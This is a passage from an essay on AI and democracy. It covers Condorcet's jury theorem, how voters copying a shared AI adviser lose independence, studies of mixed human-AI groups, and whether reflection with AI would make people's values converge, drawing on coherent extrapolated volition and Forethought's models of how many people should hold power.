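Federalism would lose one of its main purposes if people everywhere wanted the same things. It could still help fit policies to local conditions. People who all want to be safe, for example, need sea walls on the coast and avalanche barriers in the mountains. A national government with excellent AI might know enough about each place to make these decisions itself, which would weaken the case for regional governments. They would still be useful for testing policies. If nobody knew whether shops would pass a sales tax cut on to customers, one region could cut its own tax first and the others could watch the results.

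If citizens agreed only partly, regional interests would still conflict. And if a national survey had missed real disagreement, a regional government could give a small national minority a place where it was the majority. Regional power also makes it harder for a single group to seize the whole state, and that protection remains valuable however much citizens agree.

Minority rights serve different purposes, and shared values would affect them differently. As with the mosque in Masley's town, freedom of worship would rarely need protecting once everyone held the same beliefs. Other rights protect people whose circumstances are unusual. A village in the path of a planned reservoir may share all the majority's values and still need protection from the majority. If those values include putting one's own family first, the majority may need more restraint.

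If everyone agreed, there would for the moment be no minority to protect. Citizens would still need some individual rights, for instance against an office that miscalculated their pension. Raz similarly argued that his angels would need remedies, because they could misunderstand the facts and harm someone by accident.

The best reason to keep the other rights is that full agreement might not last. Children grow up and question what their parents believed, immigrants arrive, and some people change their minds. A country that had abolished freedom of worship because nobody used it would have to restore it for the first person who did, when nearly everyone else thought she was wrong. If the agreement had been only apparent, the rights would already be protecting people who had not yet spoken up.

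The case for a second elected chamber is the weakest, because two chambers would never produce different majorities if everyone fully agreed. Someone would still have to check the drafting of laws, but a revising committee or AI systems could probably do that more cheaply.

A second chamber would keep more of its purpose if agreement were only partial, because small regions might need protection from large ones. It could also help reveal disagreements that people hadn't noticed, because a delay of several months gives them time to read a bill and find that they object to it. A country could get much of the benefit of that delay by requiring parliament to pass important laws twice, with a waiting period in between.

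## What voting loses when everyone takes the same advice

If citizens all copy an adviser that is more accurate than they are, each of them becomes more likely to be right, but the majority may become less likely to be. Voting can turn many mediocre judgments into a very good one, but only if the voters make different mistakes. An electorate that takes its forecasts from a single source loses this benefit, even if its members share the same values and all want the right answer. The size of the loss depends on how independent the voters were before.

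The argument works best for questions of fact. Suppose that before the vote on the consumption tax cut, the country polls its citizens on whether the cut will leave the pension fund short within ten years.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published the classic result in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a modern version, which makes these assumptions:

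- There are two possible answers. One of them is correct, and the vote has no effect on which one it is.
- The group adopts the answer that a majority supports.
- Every voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than one half.
- The voters are right or wrong independently, so learning that one of them is right tells us nothing about the others.

It follows that the majority is more likely to be right the more voters there are (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), and that its probability of being right approaches 1. For n voters the probability is:

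P(majority right) = Σ [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The sum runs over every number k of correct votes that makes a majority. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority is right 57.5% of the time in a group of three, about 84% in a group of 101, and about 99.9% in a group of 1,001.

If 1,001 voters each have a 55% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, we should expect about 551 correct answers, and the total will hardly ever fall below the 501 needed for a majority. One voter might misread a chart and another might believe his brother-in-law, but such unrelated mistakes largely cancel out. If each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 99.9% of the time.

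The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer. The pension question does, because the fund's accounts will eventually settle it, but there may be no correct answer to whether the young owe the old a secure retirement. Even a factual question can be a problem for the theorem if people's predictions affect the outcome, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and help cause the failure.

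### Copying one adviser

Now suppose all 1,001 voters ask the same AI adviser about the pension fund and vote for its answer. If the adviser is right 80% of the time, each voter's accuracy rises from 55% to 80%. But the majority is now right only when the adviser is, so its accuracy falls from over 99.9% to 80%.

The two polls would give the opposite impression. The independent voters would typically split about 551 to 450, which would make the country look unsure, while the voters who copied would be unanimous.

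The adviser can decide the result even if most people ignore it. Let s be the share of voters who copy it. When it is wrong, only the others can be right, and 55% of them will be on average. The correct answer and the wrong one are then level when:

(1 − s) × 0.55 = 0.5

This gives s = 1/11, or about 9%. If more than about one voter in eleven copies the adviser, its mistakes tend to become the majority's mistakes. The table shows this effect with 1,001 voters.

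| Share who copy | Average voter is right | Majority is right when the adviser is wrong | Majority is right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 56.2% | 93% | 99% |
| 10% | 57.5% | 37% | 87% |
| 15% | 58.7% | 1% | 80% |
| 100% | 80.0% | 0% | 80% |

An election can withstand more copying when the independent voters are better informed. If they are right 60% of the time, wrong advice produces a wrong majority once more than one in six voters copy it. If they are right 70% of the time, the threshold is two in seven. A short conversation with an AI system can shift many people's opinions, so a popular adviser could plausibly reach any of these levels.

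In this example, a voter who is right 55% of the time and wants to be right more often should copy the adviser. In slides for a talk, *Epistemic Democracy with defensible premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2011) pointed out a conflict between the individual's interest in agreeing with experts and the group's interest in independent opinions.

### Correlation between neighbours

Real voters talk to one another, so it matters whether the theorem still holds when their votes are correlated. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that the majority's chance of being right still approaches certainty as the group grows, if the average covariance between voters is small enough. Covariance measures how much two voters' errors tend to coincide. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato 2017) extends the result to many other voting rules, and allows correlated errors as long as the average covariance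 shrinks towards zero as the population grows.

This covers much of ordinary social life. If a voter's mistakes resemble those of her friends and relatives, and people don't keep gaining friends as the country grows, then the mistakes of almost any two citizens picked at random will be uncorrelated. Pivato also shows that the result can hold after public discussion if no individual has too much influence on the discussion.

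A national adviser is exactly the sort of participant that this condition excludes. If half of all voters copy it, the average covariance is 0.5² × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.04, whether the country has a thousand voters or a hundred million, so adding voters doesn't help. (The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With only 5% copying, the covariance does not shrink to zero either, but the majority still approaches certainty.)

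Pivato adds that voters' errors which tend to go in opposite directions are even better than independent ones. He suggests that a society might encourage such errors by exposing voters to opposing opinions, which Ladha used as an argument for a free press. He says they can also arise when voters divide into rival parties. People who share the same values would then have a reason to keep an opposition party, as long as it looked for different evidence.

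### Several advisers

Copying would do much less harm if people copied different advisers. Suppose the 1,001 voters form seven groups of 143, and each group copies its own adviser. If each adviser is right 80% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right about 97% of the time.

AI systems, however, do not err independently. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks with known answers, such as whether evidence supports a claim or whether a program works. They assumed that each model gives a case a hidden score and approves it if the score passes a cutoff. The correlation ρ between these scores averaged about 0.6 among openly available models from different families, and was typically close to 1 when the same model was asked repeatedly.

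With correlated scores, even an unlimited number of models leaves some error:

error of a huge majority = Φ( −Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ )

Φ is again the bell-curve function, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If each model is right 80% of the time and the correlation between them is 0.6, the error is about 14%, compared with 20% for a single model. Li and Hai found that 21% to 90% of a single model's error would usually remain, depending on which pair of models they used to set the correlation. Getting voters to use rival companies' models would therefore help, but perhaps not much.

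A careful voter might consult several advisers and trust them if they agree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, show why that trust can be misplaced. If five advisers are independent and each is right 80% of the time, a unanimous answer is right 99.9% of the time. If all five are copies of one model, it is right only 80% of the time, though the voter sees five matching answers in both cases.

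She could learn more from how often they disagree. Five independent advisers of this quality would be unanimous on only about a third of questions, so if hers nearly always agree, she should suspect that they share their mistakes. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortage of disagreement a "dissent deficit", though easy questions can cause one too. They also find that disagreement is normal among good advisers. With twenty independent advisers that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always right, but at least two dissent about 61% of the time. A company that hid this disagreement to make its product look more confident would remove useful evidence.

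### Voters already share their evidence

The comparison so far has been unfair to the adviser because it assumes that voters were independent before it arrived. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, say that real electorates have "notoriously violated" this assumption. A secret ballot prevents one vote from influencing another, but it doesn't make the votes independent, because voters have read the same newspapers and learned the same ideas at school. Their 2011 slides give the example of economists in 2007, just before the financial crisis. Even if they had never spoken to one another, the economists would have shared theoretical assumptions and seen the same apparently safe bank balance sheets.

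The slides also show that a crowd can do worse than its members. Suppose half of all economic problems are easy, and each expert is right about them 99% of the time. The other half are difficult, and each expert is right about them 49% of the time. A single expert is then right 74% of the time. A very large group gets every easy problem right and every difficult one wrong, so it is right only 50% of the time.

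Dietrich and Spiekermann replaced Condorcet's assumptions with weaker ones. They assume that votes are independent once we account for everything that influences several voters at once, including shared evidence. They also assume that voters tend to be competent, meaning that circumstances that make each voter right 60% of the time are at least as common as those that make her right 40% of the time, and likewise for 70% and 30%, and so on. Under these assumptions, larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but their accuracy approaches a ceiling equal to the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

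This changes the result for the pension question. Suppose the published evidence about the fund is helpful three times out of four, and each voter is then right 60% of the time. The rest of the time it is misleading, perhaps because the fund has overvalued its property, and each voter is right 40% of the time. The average voter is still right 55% of the time, as before:

0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.55

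But a majority of 1,001 such voters is right about 75% of the time, instead of 99.9%, and adding more voters would not improve that. If they all copied the adviser, the majority would be right 80% of the time, so the shared adviser would make this country's vote more accurate.

The correlation that does all this damage is tiny. Whether one of these voters is right has a correlation of only about 0.03 with whether another is. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a correlated group is worth, judged by how much its vote share varies:

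effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

At a correlation of 0.03, the 1,001 voters are worth about 32 independent ones. At 0.1, a thousand are worth about ten.

The electorate was never nearly infallible, because the evidence voters share already limited its accuracy. The loss from following the same AI advice is therefore the difference between that limit and the adviser's accuracy. If the public evidence misleads people only one time in ten, the limit is 90%, and copying an adviser that is right 80% of the time still makes the electorate less accurate.

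### Diversity and ability

Another argument for large electorates rests on how people think rather than how many of them vote. Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem in 2004 about groups that search for the best solution to a problem. Each person searches with her own method until she gets stuck. The most able people tend to use similar methods, so they get stuck in similar places. In a more varied group, when one person gets stuck, another can usually take the search further. Under certain conditions, the varied group finds better solutions than a group of the most able individuals.

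The political theorist Hélène Landemore used this result to defend democracy. An assembly open to everyone brings together more ways of thinking than a small panel of experts, so she expects it to make better decisions even if its members are individually less able.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson questioned the rigour of Hong and Page's theorem in 2014. The theorem's conditions also make the top performers nearly identical to the single best one, so a group of them is easy to beat. *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability* (Karge, 2025) mentions two other complaints, that the theorem leaves out opinion leaders who influence everybody and that people who concentrate on diversity neglect what experts contribute. Russell Muirhead objected to Landemore's assumption that political questions have true answers. In Hong and Page's model, everyone can also see that a new solution is better as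 soon as somebody proposes it, but voters can't easily do that with a pension plan whose results will take decades to appear.

Shared values would suit this argument, because the people in Hong and Page's model already agree on what counts as a better solution and differ only in how they look for one. Citizens who came to want the same things but still thought in different ways would fit the model better than citizens do now. A common adviser would threaten Landemore's case if it also gave them the same way of thinking. The objection that the theorem compares a varied group with a set of copies would then have less force, because a panel of leading AI models may be rather like a set of copies.

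Karge asks when diversity beats ability in a vote. He measures a group's ability by the margin d by which its members, judging for themselves, are more likely to support the right option than a wrong one. A group is more diverse if a smaller share s of its members follows an opinion leader. When the leader is wrong, the right option's expected lead is:

d × (1 − s) − s

For voters who are right 55% of the time, d is 0.1, and the lead disappears when s reaches 1/11, the same threshold as before. Now suppose one group has a higher margin by λ, and another has a smaller share of followers by ε. The diverse group does at least as well if:

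ε ≥ λ × (1 − s) / (1 + d)

In one of Karge's examples, the margin d is 0.5 and 20% of each group follows the leader. If one group raised its margin to 0.6, it would gain as much as the other would by reducing its share of followers to about 14.7%. A small gain in independence can therefore make up for a larger gap in ability. But Karge compares the accuracy each group is guaranteed in the worst case, when a mistaken leader does as much harm as possible, so a group with a very good leader might do better by following her more.

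### People and AI systems together

In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) tested how well groups that included both people and AI models could judge whether news headlines were genuine. They had altered half of the headlines by swapping the social groups. For example, a headline reporting that men were more likely than women to feel better off now reported the reverse. The researchers gave the task to 18 language models and compared them with people who had done it in an earlier study.

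The models were individually more accurate than people, averaging 61% against 55%, but their mistakes were much more alike. On a scale from 0 (unrelated errors) to 1 (errors that match as closely as possible), pairs of models averaged 0.86 and pairs of people 0.39. Eight independent judges who were each right 61% of the time would reach about 73% by majority vote, but groups of eight models reached 65%. The comparison is rough because Abels and Lenaerts averaged the judges' ratings instead of counting votes.

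They also tried a method that estimated which judges were more reliable on each type of headline (age, ethnicity or gender) and gave them more weight. The table shows the accuracy of groups of eight.

| Members of the group | Simple average | Weighted by type of headline |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 74.9% |
| Randomly chosen models | 65.2% | 70.1% |
| Models with the best exam scores | 65.4% | 75.2% |
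| People and randomly chosen models | 64.1% | 77.7% |
| People and the models with the best exam scores | 67.8% | 81.3% |

The most accurate groups combined people with strong models. The people were often wrong, but they made different mistakes from the models, so they could correct errors that another model would have repeated. But diversity was not enough without the weights. GPT-4o, the best single model, was right 72.1% of the time and beat every group that used a simple average. These models are now old, and people might add little to a newer, more accurate one.

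An election is closer to the simple average, since every vote counts equally. The researchers needed the correct answers to other headlines to learn the weights, and most political questions have no answer key. Giving some citizens more weight than others would also offend anyone who values democracy for treating people as equals. The method seems better suited to a forecasting panel that advises voters than to the vote itself. The people in the experiment had also judged the headlines without help from the models. If they had asked GPT-4o first, each person would have been more accurate, but their answers would have been much less useful to the group.

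### When a shared adviser is the better choice

A group can still do best by following one good adviser. Small groups gain little from voting. If independent members are each right 55% of the time, a committee needs about 70 of them for its majority to be as accurate as an adviser who is right 80% of the time, so a town council of fifteen should probably take the adviser's forecast. The adviser would also help an electorate with a widespread misconception, whose members are each right less than half the time, because adding voters would make the majority more likely to be wrong.

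In a large country whose voters share most of their evidence, following an AI adviser works better than voters judging for themselves if the adviser makes mistakes less often than the public evidence misleads people. This is hard to achieve because the adviser has probably learned from the same evidence. If a fund has overvalued its property in its published accounts, an AI system that reads those accounts may be misled along with everyone else. To do better, it must have information that voters lack or notice what they missed. Its past forecasts could show whether it does this, but people need to check the ones it made when public opinion was wrong, since it adds nothing by being right when everyone else is.

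Voters can also get much of the benefit without copying the adviser. Dietrich and Spiekermann think education and discussion can raise the limit on a large group's accuracy by making more problems easy, even though they also make opinions more alike. An adviser that pointed out the doubtful property valuations and left people to judge for themselves could do the same. Estlund showed in 1994 that opinion leaders, too, can make a majority more reliable under some conditions.

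A group that wanted the most accurate answer could count the adviser's forecast as a few extra votes. When judges err independently, the best rule weights each judge's vote by the logarithm of the odds that the judge is right. Under this rule, an adviser that is right 80% of the time gets about seven times the weight of a voter who is right 55% of the time (ln(0.8/0.2) / ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 6.9). If everyone copies the adviser, its forecast in effect counts as all 1,001 votes.

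This works only if people form their own opinions before they hear the adviser's. A polling office could ask citizens to record a forecast, and anything they had noticed themselves, before showing them the adviser's forecast. The shopkeeper who had watched her competitors after the last tax cut might then mention what she saw. But nobody could stop her from asking the adviser at home first, and wanting her own forecast to be right would give her a good reason to ask.

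## Would reflection with AI lead people to the same values?

People who reflected carefully with good AI advice would probably agree on more than they do now, because some moral disagreement comes from factual mistakes and bad reasoning. There is much less reason to expect them to agree on everything. Even if they eventually would, it might be better for the people who hold power to start out with different values.

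If everyone who thought hard enough would discover what is right and want to do it, sharing power would matter less, because a dictator with good advisers would do much the same as a parliament. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill write that they were surprised by how many readers of their drafts believed something like this.

### Better minds, fewer mistakes

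People with the same principles may disagree about legalising euthanasia because they expect different consequences, or because one of them has made an error in reasoning that they would admit if somebody pointed it out. AI systems could help with both kinds of disagreement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (2006) that a superintelligence could easily surpass people in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. He later compared the greatest philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they are barely able to do philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog relies on a similar hope when he proposes handing decisions to morally reflective AI systems.

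The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky turned this hope into a proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He wanted a superintelligence to work out what people would want under better conditions, and to act on that instead of on what they ask for. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, while his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B. The superintelligence would extrapolate everyone's volition in four ways:

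- As if they knew more. A voter who supports the tax cut only because she thinks the pension fund is sound may want something else once she has seen the accounts.
- As if they thought faster, which also covers thinking better. Someone might find a simpler way to get what she wants after another week's thought.
- As if they were more the people they wish they were. Fred says he wants to kill Steve to protect others, but really he hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, so his volition leaves Steve alive.
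- As if they had "grown up farther together", because people also develop their values by dealing with one another.

Yudkowsky did not assume that people's extrapolated values would agree, although the name "coherent extrapolated volition" suggests that they would. In a clarification quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he explains that the system should act only where those values agree and otherwise keep people's options open. He thought the strength of people's preferences should count as well as their number, so that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. He also thought it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, he wrote that if our distant future selves would probably adore cheesecake for reasons we cannot understand, that is a poor reason to fill our lives with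 cheesecake but a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have.

Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that there was one grand moral theory for everyone to find. He also worried that only 20% of people might be kind on reflection, and that the other 80% would vote to exclude them. He was reluctant to rule this out, because programmers who chose the result in advance would be taking over the world. He suggested that a "Last Judge" might look at the outcome, with the power to switch the system off.

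Yudkowsky's proposal resembles an election in which everyone's wiser self votes, but nobody could check the count because those wiser selves do not exist. He saw the proposal as a temporary arrangement, and expected people to move to direct voting once their own decisions were close enough to what their wiser selves would choose.

### Walkers who leave the same spot

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would come to agree in a way that led to a future nearly as good as it could be. They think this convergence would have to be widespread (including most people with power), accurate (based on a correct understanding of what makes the future good), and motivational (leading them to act on that understanding). The last condition requires people to want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who wants to help the poor does not meet it if she would carry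 on after learning that something else was better.

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these things are useful for almost any purpose, so this agreement doesn't show that their values are nearly the same. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter will both want a cure for malaria. They may disagree once technology has met the needs they agree on. The first might then want to create lives of undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any desires in them, which the second would consider nearly worthless.

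Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, after heavy pressure from the United States government and what its president described as a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to walking. Two people who leave the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whichever way they went. After a hundred miles, even a ten-degree difference in direction will have put them about 17 miles apart. People have done very little moral reflection so far, and that may be the only reason they agree.

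The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. If they could all see the same mountain and wanted to climb it, they would get closer as they went. People dispute whether morality has such a common destination, so the comparison shows how present agreement could mislead us, but not that it does. Walkers would also stay together if they all followed one guide, wherever he took them. Leading AI models already give similar answers to many broad moral questions, so people who reflected with their help might agree simply because the models do.

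### Moral progress so far

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider past moral progress weak evidence that reflection would lead everyone to the same values. Attitudes to slavery, women and civil rights have improved in much of the world, and many countries have moved towards liberal values. If education and wisdom caused this, more of both might make people's values converge. But people today got their values from the same history they are judging, so it is unsurprising that they approve of its direction. They might admire quite different values if China had industrialised first or Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal values may also have spread because they suited industrial economies, a reason that would not apply in an economy that no longer needed human labour.

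Even real moral progress might leave out beings that do not protest their treatment. Women and enslaved people protested and organised on their own behalf, but chickens cannot, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Developers might also design digital minds that never complain about being servants. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that societies can get worse without noticing, and give the example of factory farming, which did not exist in 1900.

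I don't think these points cancel the evidence entirely. Many people who gained from slavery came to oppose it after hearing arguments and testimony, which is some sign that reflection can move people against their interests. But abolishing slavery also took wars and the British navy, so it is hard to say how much reflection achieved.

### Advice that people might not take

A superintelligent adviser could run billions of simulations of how its user's views would develop over millions of years, but the user might still ignore the results. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, someone buying her partner a birthday present may suspect that after endless reflection she would see no reason to favour her partner over a stranger, but she will probably buy the present anyway. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, rather than whether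 it is wrong. Some conclusions might also be impossible to explain. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to persuading a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC that online privacy is important.

In their main argument, they first consider the possibility that moral realists are right and some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. In that case, good reasoning might lead many people to the same beliefs, but the truth could be so strange or demanding that few would want to act on it. People who suspected this might prefer not to find out, much as some people avoid being lectured about how much they should give to charity.

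If no moral truths exist independently of what people want, people's motives are less of an obstacle, because what is right for each person depends on what she would want after reflecting in a way she approves of. But different people would have little reason to end up wanting the same thing. Even two people who became convinced that only pleasure matters could disagree about what pleasure is, which experiences contain the most of it and what kinds of mind to create. They might also reflect differently, with one trusting her first intuitions and the other giving them up for a simpler theory.

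Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that full convergence is unlikely, but their standard is very demanding. They believe that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value possible, so small disagreements could keep people from reaching one. A country setting its consumption tax needs far less agreement. Two people who disagreed about the best possible experience could still agree that pensioners should not go hungry. Reflection might therefore make ordinary politics calmer while leaving people divided about what to do with great wealth and power. Those disputes would matter more as a society grew richer.

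### Must ideal reasoners agree?

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that people would agree under ideal conditions. They call this idea the Axiom of Rational Convergence and compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Geometers who replace Euclid's axiom get different geometries, each consistent and suited to a different kind of surface. Leibo and colleagues think one can likewise build a theory of AI safety that treats disagreement as permanent.

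Leibo and colleagues point out that Christians believe each person has a soul and Buddhists deny it. Some cultures think fairness means equal shares, while others reward effort, meet needs or respect rank. People also differ over what counts as a good argument. Some may trust experiments, and others scripture or the wisdom of their elders. If people reason by different standards, more reasoning will not necessarily bring them together. The paper cites research suggesting that many disagreements persist despite education, information and time to think.

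Like the evidence for convergence, this evidence comes only from the early stages of reflection, because nobody has reflected for a thousand years with superhuman help. The comparison with geometry is also imperfect. Mathematicians can choose their axioms, but whether people would agree after ideal reflection seems to be a question of fact. Leibo and colleagues themselves say it is better to study that question than to assume an answer.

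Leibo and colleagues criticise coherent extrapolated volition for treating people's actual disagreements as noise to filter out. Yudkowsky could reply that his system would leave people's options open wherever their volitions diverged. Leibo and colleagues recognise that careful versions of the idea allow for a lot of uncertainty. They object more deeply that it still ranks an imagined wish above what people say they want, which could become an excuse for coercion. Yudkowsky saw this danger among human beings, and wrote that if someone called Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to know Fred's volition better than Fred does. He thought different precautions would apply to a superintelligence, but Fred would be even less likely to win an argument with one than with a politician.

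Leibo and colleagues replace the search for the true values with the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of moral progress as sewing together a large quilt of many colours. The stitches are courts, parliaments and habits of compromise, which hold communities together without making them alike. People can accept a judge's ruling, for example, while thinking it wrong. The best argument for this approach may be that it does not depend on whether people's values would converge. A country will lose little by keeping its courts and parliament if its citizens come to agree, but it will be in trouble if it dismantles them expecting an agreement that never comes.

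### Would agreement be good?

Different values can be useful while people are still finding out what is right. In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reports an argument by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen that society gains when people care intensely about different things, since some will work on curing cancer while others help the homeless. It also gains when a few people explore unusual moral ideas. Most of these ideas will be mistaken, but abolishing slavery was once an unusual moral idea too.

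Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) tries to estimate how much of this diversity would be best. It concerns powerholders, the people who will jointly shape the future if AI concentrates power. In its simplest model, they bid for the resources of space, and there are three types:

- "Bodhisattvas" have the correct values and want to use as much of the universe as possible to pursue them.
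- "Rivals" want the same resources just as badly for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or untouched wilderness.
- "Easygoers", who are nearly everyone, want a pleasant life in our own galaxy and care little about the rest.

The easygoers bid up the price of nearby space and leave distant space cheap, so the bodhisattvas and rivals divide it between them. The value of the future is the bodhisattvas' share. If p is the proportion of powerholders who are bodhisattvas, q is the proportion who are rivals, and there are N powerholders, the expected share is:

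expected share = p / (p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one powerholder is a bodhisattva or a rival. The fraction in front is the share bodhisattvas can then expect. Suppose one powerholder in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. A thousand powerholders will probably include neither, in which case the distant resources go to waste. A group of 100,000 will almost certainly include some of both, and each side can expect half. Adding more powerholders after that makes the result more predictable but does not raise the bodhisattvas' expected share.

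A fourth type, "destroyers", would ruin everything if even one had power. The table's last column adds one destroyer per million people.

| Powerholders | Expected share of value | Expected share with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one person could do so much damage, and guesses that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million would want to do it or would recklessly risk it. Diversity has other drawbacks, since people with different values may fight, fail to coordinate or threaten one another. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, Alice does not care about animals but Bob does, so she threatens to mistreat a great many unless he gives her what she wants. Bob would be safer if everyone shared his values.

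Powerholders might also improve one another's values. A dictator surrounded by flatterers, human or artificial, may never hear a serious objection. Forethought thinks ten to a hundred powerholders would be enough to solve most of this problem. A larger group is more likely to include someone who champions a rare but important moral idea, or who tells her AI systems to search every known moral view for insights. Adding people might continue to bring this benefit until the group reaches about 10,000.

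### Paying for what everyone wants a little

The first model works only if rivals are rare. If one powerholder in a hundred were a rival and one in 10,000 a bodhisattva, the bodhisattvas could never expect more than about 1%. People with competing goals may still share some weaker ones. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a million people each own a galaxy. Each person can fill hers with copies of herself or with something everybody values, such as happy civilisations. Each values the copies a thousand times as much, so anyone acting alone will choose copies. If all million agree to create happy civilisations instead, each gives up one galaxy of copies and gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much to her, which leaves her a thousand times better off by her own standards.

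In general, if a person values a unit spent on the shared good at m times a unit spent on her private one, N people can all gain from such a deal only if:

N ≥ 1/m

If m is one thousandth, it takes at least a thousand people. Forethought guesses that m could plausibly be from one to one millionth, so spreading power more widely could help until about a million people held it.

Each person would do better still if everyone else paid for the shared good. A contract that needs every signature fails if one person refuses, and one that needs only 90% of them tempts people to hope they will be in the other 10%. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Forethought therefore favours governments that can tax people to pay for shared goods they vote for. Such a bargain is useful only when people's values partly overlap,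 since people with identical values wouldn't need it and people who shared nothing would have nothing to bargain over.

The bargain may not cover the most widely shared goods. If a nationalist values her country's benefit a hundred times as much as humanity's, she will prefer a deal with a billion compatriots to one with ten billion people worldwide. The bargain also assumes that people respond to a good offer. Today people rarely give more to charity when they learn how much good a small donation can do.

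### How many people should hold power?

Forethought combines these considerations in a model and estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and one million, if they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. The estimate depends heavily on guesses, such as the proportion of bodhisattvas, which Forethought puts anywhere from one person in four to one in a million. The model also leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who tend to seize it. Members of a small group that took over together would probably be alike, so they would provide less diversity than the same number of randomly chosen people. For reasons like these, Forethought's best guess is that the best number is higher than the model's estimate.

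The first model is a case against dictatorship rather than for giving everyone a vote, because even a million people would be only about one in 8,000 of those now alive. Its bodhisattvas also succeed by buying what others don't want, whereas in an election one voter in 10,000 would be outvoted. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a majority could ban things it has no use for but a minority values highly. The model therefore supports minority rights more than majority rule. The argument about shared goods gives more support to elections, because somebody has to decide how to spend tax money.

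Shared AI advisers could undo the benefit of having many powerholders. If a million people all took their values from one adviser, they would be like a single powerholder in the model, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of having the right values. An adviser that was good at ethics might have a far better chance. As with copying a forecast, the result would depend on how good the one source was, but that is much harder to check for values than for forecasts.

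### If there is no moral truth

Forethought's model does not require moral facts to exist. It defines "correct" values as those its author would endorse on reflection. Someone who denies that there are moral facts can substitute the values she herself would endorse on reflection, and p becomes the chance that a random powerholder would come to share them. A bodhisattva and a rival could then both accept the model, each thinking of herself as the bodhisattva. Someone with very unusual values would have a low p and should expect less from diversity.

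But this reading gives a person a reason to spread power only if she does not expect to hold it all herself. If she held it all, she could use every distant galaxy as she wished, whereas sharing power might leave her with half. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that someone who was certain that nobody else would converge with her would have an argument for seeking power. They reply that nobody should be certain of this, and that people can usually achieve more by improving a future in which many would converge. That reply may not persuade someone who already has an army and is confident that others would not converge with her. Her subjects could still object to being at her mercy, whether or not there are moral facts about how distant galaxies should be used.

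The argument about shared goods holds up better, because everyone who joins the bargain gains by her own standards, though people outside it may not. Forethought notes that a coalition might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, while a minority might have preferred the coalition's members to spend the money on themselves. A moral realist in that minority could say the coalition had made a mistake. Someone who thinks there is no moral truth could still argue that the coalition's members would change their minds if they reflected, but if they had reflected and still wanted the punishments, she would have to outvote them.

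## What self-government could mean if values converged

The power to outvote people matters little while everyone agrees. Suppose the whole country favours the consumption tax cut, for reasons people would still accept after long reflection, and parliament passes it. A year later one shopkeeper, and nobody else, comes to think that the country has broken a promise to its pensioners and should restore the old rate.

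A citizen who wants to change a law has no right to get her way. But if she can't make her case, win people over and eventually change the law, citizens have lost the power to revise the decisions that bind them, even though they like the laws they have.

Writers on AI and democracy have suggested several arrangements that might preserve that power. AI systems could represent each person's values in every decision, citizens could make the final decisions and use AI to inform themselves, or power could stay spread across many places and many AI systems. Most of these writers had a divided public in mind. The shopkeeper is a harder case, because an arrangement can represent a large minority well and still fail to represent one person.

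### Training a model on people who disagree

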